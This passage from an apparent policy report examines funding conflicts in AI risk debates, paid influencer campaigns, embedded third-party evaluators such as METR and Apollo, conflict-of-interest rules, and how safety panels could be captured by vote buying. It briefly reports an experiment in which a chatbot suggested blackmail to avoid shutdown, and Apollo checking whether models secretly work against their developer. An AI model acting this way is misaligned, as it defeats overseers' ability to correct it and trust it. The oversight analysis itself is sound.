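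Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation, is by far the largest of these funders, according to Weiss-Blatt. It replied that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum recognise the risks. It is now called Coefficient Giving and also funds technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. The $1 billion therefore covers research as well as publicity, and some of that research could produce findings that make people less worried.

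Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network is more fragmented than Sacks suggests. He added that rich people's belief in a risk is no reason to dismiss the risk. That is right about the risk, but it does not address the concern about the experts' independence.

Sacks's claim about the public is weaker. He compared a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms with the American figure of 39%, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely their newspapers can criticise a technology that the government promotes. If donors had created American distrust, people should fear what the donors warn about. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who themselves work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction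 lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. Sacks has an interest of his own too, as he comes from venture capital and has since launched an AI super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections.

### Paid influencers in 2026

Both sides have paid influencers to spread their message. The best-known sponsor on the industry side is Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes candidates who want to regulate AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given the super PAC $25 million. In May 2026 *WIRED* reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The reporter, Taylor Lorenz, learned of the campaign when someone tried to recruit her.

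OpenAI says that it is not affiliated with either group and has given them no money, and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. In June, however, Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, according to Obsolete. OpenAI again denied funding the group. Brockman's donation ties one of the company's leaders to the campaign, but does not show that OpenAI directed the messages.

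Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, also connected Build American AI to two seemingly opposed X accounts. One mocked "doomers". The other, called John Doomer, warned of an imminent apocalypse and posted violent language about Altman. If the connection is real, somebody was manufacturing an extreme opponent, which could discredit people who raise the same dangers honestly. A developer facing a safety panel could similarly arrange, in secret, for wild objections to its own system so that the serious ones looked foolish by association.

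In November, the Midas Project's publication, Model Republic, followed this with *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money, over more than a year, to promote articles largely favourable to the AI industry. The articles included defences of selling chips to China and attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship, though one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Radauskas (2026) noted in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* that the alleged campaigns also included posts against Anthropic. The investigators, who are critics of the industry, inferred the payments.

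AI safety groups were also recruiting influencers, the Inquirer reported in April. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had paid for 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, another nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but a single paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme, which had 1.8 million views. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it was silly to believe AI would kill everyone. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, required participants to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, though they could cover jobs instead of catastrophe.

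Drew Spartz, a speaker at the fellowship's final event, explained how he had rescued an unpopular video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but he put it in the title because it attracted attention, and the title alone would give viewers a poor idea of the researchers' main findings.

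More money goes into conventional politics. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on an effort to win Republican support for AI safeguards. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $1.2 million a year on videos, far less than either the $15 million for that project or Brockman's donation. But the larger sums are not all for influencers, so they are not evidence of which side pays more for online posts.

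On the evidence so far, the industry's campaigns were more secretive than those of the Future of Life Institute, which advertised its funding openly. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Midas Project investigates AI companies and would be less likely to look for hidden payments from their critics. View counts do not measure persuasion. If these campaigns affect a safety verdict, they will probably do so by influencing the politicians and customers who decide whether to trust it.

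### No tobacco files for AI so far

Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that they could not prove that technology companies intended to influence academics, because no litigation had opened the companies' files as it had the tobacco industry's. No court case appears to have released a comparable collection from an AI developer since then, though Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of the founders' emails public. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The email suggests that he took the subject as seriously in private as in public and was already thinking about competition. The tobacco files were so damaging because they showed what the companies' scientists knew about the dangers of a product on sale, and Altman's email does not show that.

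The nearest equivalents come from leaks. Abdalla and Abdalla cite internal Google documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain topics, including the effects of AI. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025), Google also dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models. This is evidence that Google tried to soften its own scientists' publications, but not that it planned to create doubt among outside experts.

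The same paper describes documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress about children's safety on its apps and virtual-reality headsets. The employees alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including on children using the headsets. Meta said that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. These allegations resemble the tobacco case more closely, but they concern virtual reality and social media. The employees also chose which documents to hand over, whereas a court can require a company to produce those that help its defence too.

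According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and asked him to tone down his warnings about AI, partly because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Zuckerberg clearly had a commercial motive, but he probably also believed the warnings were wrong, since he said so publicly.

No equivalent of the tobacco files has come to light to support the charge of manufactured alarm. Such a record would show executives or donors privately dismissing a danger while paying others to spread fear of it. The donors openly want more people to worry about AI, but that does not prove they are being deceitful.

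| Charge | Funding tie | Measured shift in conclusions | Internal proof of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies manufacture doubt | Strong | None for AI; a shift in topics for social media | Limited, from leaks about companies' own research |
| Companies manufacture alarm | Moderate, since leading developers pay for safety research | None | None |
| Donors manufacture alarm | Strong | None | None of deceit |

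The middle column would be the easiest to fill. Researchers could collect papers that assess the same risk in the same AI models, hide the names and funding, and ask independent readers to rate how dangerous each paper makes the model look. They could then compare the ratings of papers funded by companies, by the safety donors, and by neither. If the company-funded papers made the models look less dangerous than the papers with neither kind of funding did, and the donor-funded papers made them look more dangerous, both charges would have some support.

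## Who pays and picks AI evaluators and advisory panels

Outsiders can test a leading AI model as customers, but they need the developer's permission to examine how it trained the model, how its staff use it or what its internal safety tests found. In September 2026 several developers promised to allow this through *embedded evaluation*, in which a third-party evaluator's staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. These evaluators do not issue formal safety verdicts, but a future panel would probably rely on their reports or recruit members from among them. For now, the developer usually chooses the evaluators, decides what they see and has some control over what they publish.

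### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. According to METR, its income comes from foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. AI companies do give it large numbers of free *tokens*, the units of text they use to measure how much someone uses their models. METR would otherwise have to buy these, so it still depends on the developers for something of value.

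Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study in the second half of 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

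Readers can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to the study's conclusions except where the text notes it, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

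METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its power over the text to remove unwelcome conclusions. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic did not remove supporting details, because only METR and Anthropic know what those were.

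Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the work, although Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In December 2025, the two companies also announced a joint group to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. An evaluator with that much business at stake would lose more than its evaluation fee if it fell out with the developer.

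Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the companies they evaluate and do not depend on them financially. METR, as an organisation, easily meets both. Whether Accenture meets the second depends on how much of its income comes from Anthropic's products. Because Accenture is so large, that income may be a small share of its total but a large share of one division's.

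### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose all four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them good choices but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI gives each assessor the internal resources it considers necessary for a particular assessment, such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and talks with researchers.

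Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It will examine four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this method of trying to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Specific claims are easier to test than a general assurance of safety, but a developer could leave out the claims it expects to fail. Whoever the assessor is, failing to find an attempt at subversion during internal use would not prove that there was none.

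OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Under a stricter rule for conversations, Apollo cannot publish information based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

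This rule protects OpenAI from having one employee's mistake published as fact. It also weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, hearing candid doubts that nobody has written down. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a test was stopped early because the results looked bad, and no record of the decision exists. Readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

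METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the agreement fixes which run it studies. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire may still find it hard to assess a possible future buyer impartially.

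### The Forum's letter and AEF-1

Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators. The Forum's standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), includes a checklist for evaluators to publish with their results. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to 4 December 2025.

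On 18 September 2026 the network published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier AI companies that more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. The signatories wanted companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and to let them disagree publicly with each other and with the company. They also wanted evaluators to have the access of a highly privileged employee, direct contact with the board, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits or loss of funding. Under their conditions, companies could redact information only for a limited time, to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

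The signatories also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control. In their view, frontier companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. By that standard, Accenture's work with Anthropic's models is a problem even if its evaluators are scrupulous. The METR and Apollo arrangements fall short on publication because the AI company in each can remove evidence, not just trade secrets unconnected with safety.

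People who disagree about AI's dangers signed the letter. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who rejects numerical estimates of that risk. Miles Brundage, lead author of the January proposal for four levels of audit assurance, also signed. Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted the letter's conditions. That is a reason to check the conditions carefully, but most of them would also make an evaluator harder for a developer to control.

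### Gaps in the conflict rules

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the studies of industry influence on social media research, has published the most detailed criticism of the Forum in two posts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how money and staff move among AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) goes through AEF-1 and argues that an evaluator could meet it while having serious conflicts of interest.

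AEF-1 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", a requirement that Bak-Coleman quotes and that matters for all of his complaints. On an ordinary reading, it covers a recent job or a relative's shares. Bak-Coleman's stronger point is that the checklist's specific questions leave out many such ties. An evaluator could answer every question truthfully and still have a conflict that most readers would want to know about. Disclosure under the general requirement would then depend on what the evaluator considers relevant.

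One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month can answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually ask about earlier years too. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman found that METR's February to March report, which covered OpenAI, credited a METR employee who had recently left OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report did not mention the job. He also names a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

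Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding. People who have trained frontier models are among the few who know where to look for faults, so a ban on former employees would exclude needed expertise. Disclosure would take almost no effort. Former employees may be biased either for or against the company.

One evaluator who worked on METR's Anthropic assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked for the company. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this. METR deserves credit for disclosing something the checklist didn't specifically cover, but its disclosure also confirms that the checklist has a gap. Disclosure alone is a weak remedy because an evaluator hoping for a job has a direct reason to please the company. American accountants' professional rules require auditors in that position to stop working on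 the client's audit. AEF-1 could adopt the same rule without losing much expertise, because the conflict is usually temporary.

AEF-1 bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over its evaluator. Bak-Coleman reads it as not expressly barring a rival from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding. This gap could lead to a false block if a rival wanted the evaluator to find fault with a safe system. American heart specialists have stricter rules for writing medical guidelines, under which panel members with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

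Goodfire, for example, received investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 would require disclosure but would not stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The September letter would go further than AEF-1, since its signatories object to ownership or governance by frontier companies in general. Both would probably still allow a small investment.

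**Family and friends.** Bak-Coleman imagines an AI company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an organisation that evaluates the company. No specific question in the checklist would catch this. The minimum rule in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* has a similar limit. It requires staff to step aside if they, a spouse, a partner or a dependant have a significant financial interest in the developer, but it does not cover siblings or parents. Staff must also report other potential conflicts, which Transluce can handle case by case.

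Friendships are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) relies mainly on METR's own words as evidence of closeness. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' rules on independence. An evaluator could at least bar staff from assessing a close friend's or partner's team. Readers of a general disclosure can't tell whether such friendships involve the people who wrote a particular report.

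A developer may deny future access to an evaluator who publishes a harsh report. A standard for evaluators cannot fix this, because the developer makes the decision. Developers' choices can also make the field more lenient without changing any evaluator's findings. Suppose 100 strict and 100 lenient evaluators start out working with developers, and each year developers drop 20% of the strict ones and 5% of the lenient ones. After five years, about 33 strict and 77 lenient evaluators remain, so 70% of the field is lenient. All of them may be sincere, as the researchers are in Holman and Bruner's model of drug research.

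The September letter asks companies to promise not to retaliate, but a developer can always say that it dropped an evaluator for some other reason. A multi-year contract would help, since the developer would have to show cause to end it early. Gyges notes that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose whether their donors own stakes in AI companies. METR names many of its donors, so readers can look for such ties. Its list includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and gifts recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led the funding round. METR refuses money from Anthropic and its employees but accepts some that originates with people who have invested in the company.

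Such a donor could gain from a report that makes Anthropic look safe or one that makes a rival look dangerous. Tallinn has also funded many efforts to slow AI down, which could reduce the value of an AI company's shares, so the direction of any pressure is hard to predict. A fund between the donor and the evaluator makes direct pressure less likely. Still, evaluators could ask major donors to declare their AI holdings and publish the answers, much as journals do with authors.

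### Too close to the companies or to their critics

Transluce's accounts show how the same money can support opposite suspicions. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took no money from either company and had done no paid evaluations as of November 2026. It is now assessing OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

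Transluce chose to publish figures on its funding from AI companies' employees. Readers could use them to argue that Transluce will go easy on all AI companies because their employees fund it, or that it will be hard on OpenAI because Anthropic's employees give more. The figures cannot settle either charge. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the company when they gave the money, so the percentages would not include a gift from someone who had just left with valuable shares.

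Bak-Coleman objects both to the evaluators' links with industry and to their dependence on effective altruist donors. He regards the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank theory, so he has reason to worry that its believers will do the evaluating. One of his examples is Page Hedley, the head of Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism.

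Politicians and executives who want fewer rules can cite the same links to argue that evaluators will exaggerate danger. David Sacks's charge against a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors would apply to METR as readily as to campaigners, because METR has received money through Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR's mission is to warn of catastrophic mistakes, so people who consider such mistakes unlikely will seldom apply to work there. Like the climate researchers whom the energy secretary chose, METR's staff would not need to be told what to conclude.

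METR's recent findings don't fit well with the charge that it exaggerates risk or the charge that it tries to please Anthropic. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low, but it also suggested that the company had missed a warning threshold. Two findings are a small sample, though, and a biased evaluator might publish a mixed report to look balanced. A better test would be to give the same models and records to METR and to an evaluator with no links to effective altruism or AI companies, then compare the findings each reached before seeing the other's.

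METR's conflict policy sensibly tells staff to write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman quotes this test against METR and thinks many outsiders would, asking readers to imagine oil companies' investors funding the evaluators of oil companies. Staff who work among the same people every day are poorly placed to judge how outsiders would react, so METR could show the disclosures to a sample of outsiders and ask them.

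### Whether evaluation mainly helps the companies

Some critics worry more about how outside evaluation is set up than about any individual's bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people and do more to protect AI companies than the public. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will lead to meaningful oversight.

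An evaluation can protect a company even if every sentence in it is true. The developer may cite it in court as proof of reasonable care, show it to investors, or point to it when legislators propose an inspector with legal powers. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR did its work there. Gyges thinks presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. Anthropic maintains that outside evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it.

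The critics are right that a voluntary evaluator cannot do a regulator's job. METR cannot stop a release, demand a document that Anthropic withholds, or return against the company's wishes. These limits are an argument for adding legal powers, but the public would probably know less if METR had waited for those powers before starting work. The signatories of the Forum's letter also want embedded evaluation to complement other outside scrutiny, not replace it.

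A company benefits most unfairly when people mistake a narrow finding for a general one. If METR reports on one training run at OpenAI, readers may think independent experts have examined OpenAI's safety as a whole. An evaluator can reduce this risk if the first paragraph of its report names the important questions it was not allowed to study. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

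### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. It does not test models or issue safety verdicts, but its reports could still influence many national decisions about what counts as safe.

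The UN secretary-general holds an open call for candidates and recommends a list of 40 members for the AI panel, whom the General Assembly then appoints. More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved the secretary-general's list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No AI company chooses the members, so it is hard for any one company to pack the panel. But the secretary-general's office has a great deal of influence, because it could draw up lists that reflect very different views of AI, and governments vote on the list as a whole.

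The UN panel's rules bar UN employees and allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The affiliation limit would stop a developer from filling the panel with its own staff, but ten professors at ten universities could all have grants from that developer, because a funder does not count as an affiliation. They could also all have grants from a donor who wants stricter AI regulation. If the UN published members' main funders over the past few years in one searchable list, outsiders could count such overlaps.

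The nationality limit also excludes some of the people who know the leading models best, because American and Chinese companies build most of those models. But it makes the panel's agreement more informative, because a conclusion shared by experts from nearly 40 countries is less likely to reflect one government's wishes. An AI certification panel would face the same trade-off, but it would need more detailed technical knowledge than a panel that summarises published research.

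### Pooled money, licences and sealed tests

Paying evaluators from a common fund would address the most obvious conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small. If ten companies contributed equally and one stopped paying after a harsh report, the fund would lose 10% of its income, whereas an evaluator paid directly by that company might lose an entire contract.

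Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the companies together and provide the initial funding. This is a practical way to start, but the contributors would share an interest in lenient evaluation, and if they governed the fund, it could favour evaluators who were easy on all of them. The Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the factories, so it offers little support for a fund that lets each developer keep choosing its evaluator.

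The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. Its premise is that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors that the companies select. A clearinghouse could assign evaluators at random from its accredited list, so developers could neither choose their evaluators nor reward friendly ones with repeat work. However, anyone who captured the clearinghouse would gain influence over every evaluation. Having one body accredit evaluators and another fund them would reduce that risk.

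Amodei's November proposal includes licensing, which would let a government decide who may evaluate AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

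Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators and those with serious conflicts of interest, which leaves developers fewer lenient firms to choose from. It also gives licensed evaluators a reason to be careful, since they could lose their licences. But officials who want a particular result could license only evaluators likely to deliver it, much as a health secretary replaced the American vaccine committee. Expensive requirements could also leave the work to large consulting firms, which are the most likely to have other business with developers. A licensing law could limit both problems by specifying the grounds for refusing a licence, allowing appeals to a court and charging small nonprofits lower fees.

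The four assurance levels that Brundage helped devise address a different weakness: two reports may look alike even though one evaluator saw far more than the other. If each report were labelled with its level, readers would know roughly what the evaluator could have missed, but not whether the evaluator had wanted to miss it. The levels would therefore work best alongside rules on who chooses and pays evaluators.

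Some of the disputes over redaction would disappear if a test could run without either side seeing the other's secrets. The evaluator would encrypt its questions, and the developer would encrypt its model. Both would check that the software on a sealed computer would release only an agreed result, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refused, and then load their files onto it. Neither could read the other's files, so the developer could not train the model to pass those questions and the evaluator could not copy the model. The computer could also record a digital fingerprint of the model, which inspectors could later compare with that of the version on sale.

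Secrecy would make a badly designed test harder to notice. An evaluator working for a rival could fill the test with trick questions and report a high failure rate, and the developer could not challenge it. A developer could also hire an evaluator whose questions were too easy. A neutral examiner could guard against both by reading a sample of the questions before the test and keeping a sealed copy in case of a dispute. The method also suits tests with countable results better than METR's work at Anthropic, where staff had to interview people and interpret evidence that supported more than one conclusion.

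## What it takes to block or force a verdict under each voting rule

If a panel votes on a safety verdict, an interested party can try to capture the voters instead of the evaluators. The number it must capture depends on the voting threshold and can be calculated for any panel with simple arithmetic.

### Blocking and forcing a verdict

Suppose that a panel has n members and that k of them must vote in favour before it declares a system safe. To be certain of forcing a favourable verdict, somebody must capture k members. To be certain of blocking one, they must capture n − k + 1, because the remaining k − 1 members are one vote short. The two numbers always add up to the same total:

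k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

Raising the threshold by one vote therefore makes a favourable verdict one member harder to force and one member easier to block. For a panel of 15:

| Rule | Votes needed to declare a system safe | Members to capture for a certain block | Members to capture for a certain pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Four-fifths | 12 | 4 | 12 |
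| Unanimity | 15 | 1 | 15 |

The best threshold depends on who is likely to try to capture members. If a developer could capture three times as many members as any opponent could, a four-fifths rule would require it to capture three times as many to force a verdict as an opponent would need to block one. If both sides had similar resources, a majority rule would treat them equally. Unanimity makes sense only where a false block would do little harm or nobody would want one. The effect of a block also depends on what happens by default when there is no verdict.

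A larger panel can make it harder both to block a verdict and to force one. With 45 members and a four-fifths rule, it takes 10 captured members to guarantee a block and 36 to guarantee a pass. Under a unanimity rule, however, one captured member can block a verdict on a panel of any size.

The other way to protect both sides is to make members harder to capture, but a buyer will start with the cheapest members. If the 15 members would sell their votes for $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $150,000, buying a majority would cost $360,000. Blocking a verdict under unanimity would cost only $10,000, however incorruptible the other 14 were.

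### When honest members already disagree

An interested party rarely has to start from nothing, because some honest members will already agree with it. Suppose that 15 honest members would split 11 to 4. The number of votes that somebody must flip is then much smaller:

| Rule | Votes to flip to block a system that 11 think safe | Votes to flip to clear a system that 11 think dangerous |
|---|---|---|
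| Majority | 4 | 4 |
| Two-thirds | 2 | 6 |
| Four-fifths | 0 | 8 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 11 |

The zeros mean that honest disagreement has already blocked the system, so an opponent of a safe system would not need to interfere. The developer would have to flip one vote under a four-fifths rule and four under unanimity. A strict threshold can therefore give even the developer of a safe system a reason to interfere with the panel.

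Under the two-thirds rule, a campaign of manufactured doubt could block the system without capturing anyone, by making two of its 11 supporters sincerely unsure.

### Captured members drawn by chance

Drawing members by lot stops anyone from choosing a friendly panel, but some people in the pool may already be captured. Suppose that 10% of a large pool would vote to block any favourable verdict, and that a lottery picks 15 people. The chance that none of them is captured is 0.9 multiplied by itself 15 times, or 21%, so 79% of panels would include at least one. The same method gives the chance of drawing enough captured members to be certain of a block:

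| Share of the pool captured | Unanimity (at least 1) | Four-fifths (at least 4) | Two-thirds (at least 6) | Majority (at least 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 79% | 5.6% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 96% | 35% | 6.1% | 0.4% |

Unanimity works poorly when a lottery picks the panel, because even a pool that is 95% honest would more often than not produce a panel with at least one captured member, who could veto the verdict. A lottery is much less likely to seat enough captured members to force a pass. If the captured 10% of the pool worked for a developer instead, they would get the ten votes they need under a two-thirds rule in about one in five million draws.

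Contested cases are more vulnerable than the table suggests. Suppose three of the 15 members would honestly vote against a system under the four-fifths rule. The system then needs all 12 other votes. If each of those 12 members has a 10% chance of being captured, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them is.

When the panel is drawn from the pool that is 10% captured, enlarging it to 45 members lowers the chance of a guaranteed block from 5.6% to 1.2% under the four-fifths rule but raises it from 79% to 99% under unanimity.

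### Paying only for a decisive vote

An outsider can sometimes buy a committee's decision for almost nothing, even when it needs many votes, as Dal Bó (2004) showed in *Bribing Voters*. In his example, three neighbours own a green together, and a builder wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses. The sale needs two votes and would leave each neighbour $10,000 worse off.

The builder promises each neighbour one cent for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each neighbour then faces three possibilities:

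1. Both of the others vote no. The sale fails either way, and voting yes earns a cent.
2. Both of the others vote yes. The sale goes through either way, and voting yes earns a cent.
3. The others split. A yes vote decides the matter and costs the neighbour $10,000, but the builder pays $10,000.01.

Voting yes leaves each neighbour a cent better off however the others vote, so all three vote yes. The sale passes by three votes to none, so no single vote was decisive, and the builder owes three cents for a decision that has cost the neighbours $30,000. Discussing the offer beforehand would not help, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to vote no.

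Dal Bó proves that these *pivotal bribes* work on a committee of any size under any threshold short of unanimity. They fail to force a pass under unanimity because every favourable vote is then decisive. If 15 members would each lose $10,000 from a false clearance, the developer would owe them the full $150,000.

Unanimity offers no such protection against a false block. An opponent could reverse the offer and promise each member a cent for voting against the system, plus full compensation if that vote was decisive. All 15 members would vote against it, and the opponent would pay only 15 cents in total, because no vote is decisive when any one of the others is enough to block the system.

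Real bribery is seldom this cheap because the scheme depends on several conditions. In Dal Bó's 2007 version of the paper, the key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently. In the basic model, members also believe the outsider's promise, care about the result but not about how they vote, and cannot make binding contracts with one another. A buyer who can offer only a flat price per vote must compensate a majority in full, which would cost $80,000 on the panel of 15. Competition from a second buyer also ends free capture, although free capture can survive if entering the bidding costs even a little.

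A developer is unlikely to put such an offer to scientists in writing, but a less exact version is easier to imagine. Testimony discussed in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* suggests that Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. A juror who believes the verdict is already settled has less reason to refuse the money. Likewise, an expert who thinks a system will be cleared anyway may see little harm in voting for it and keeping a consultancy.

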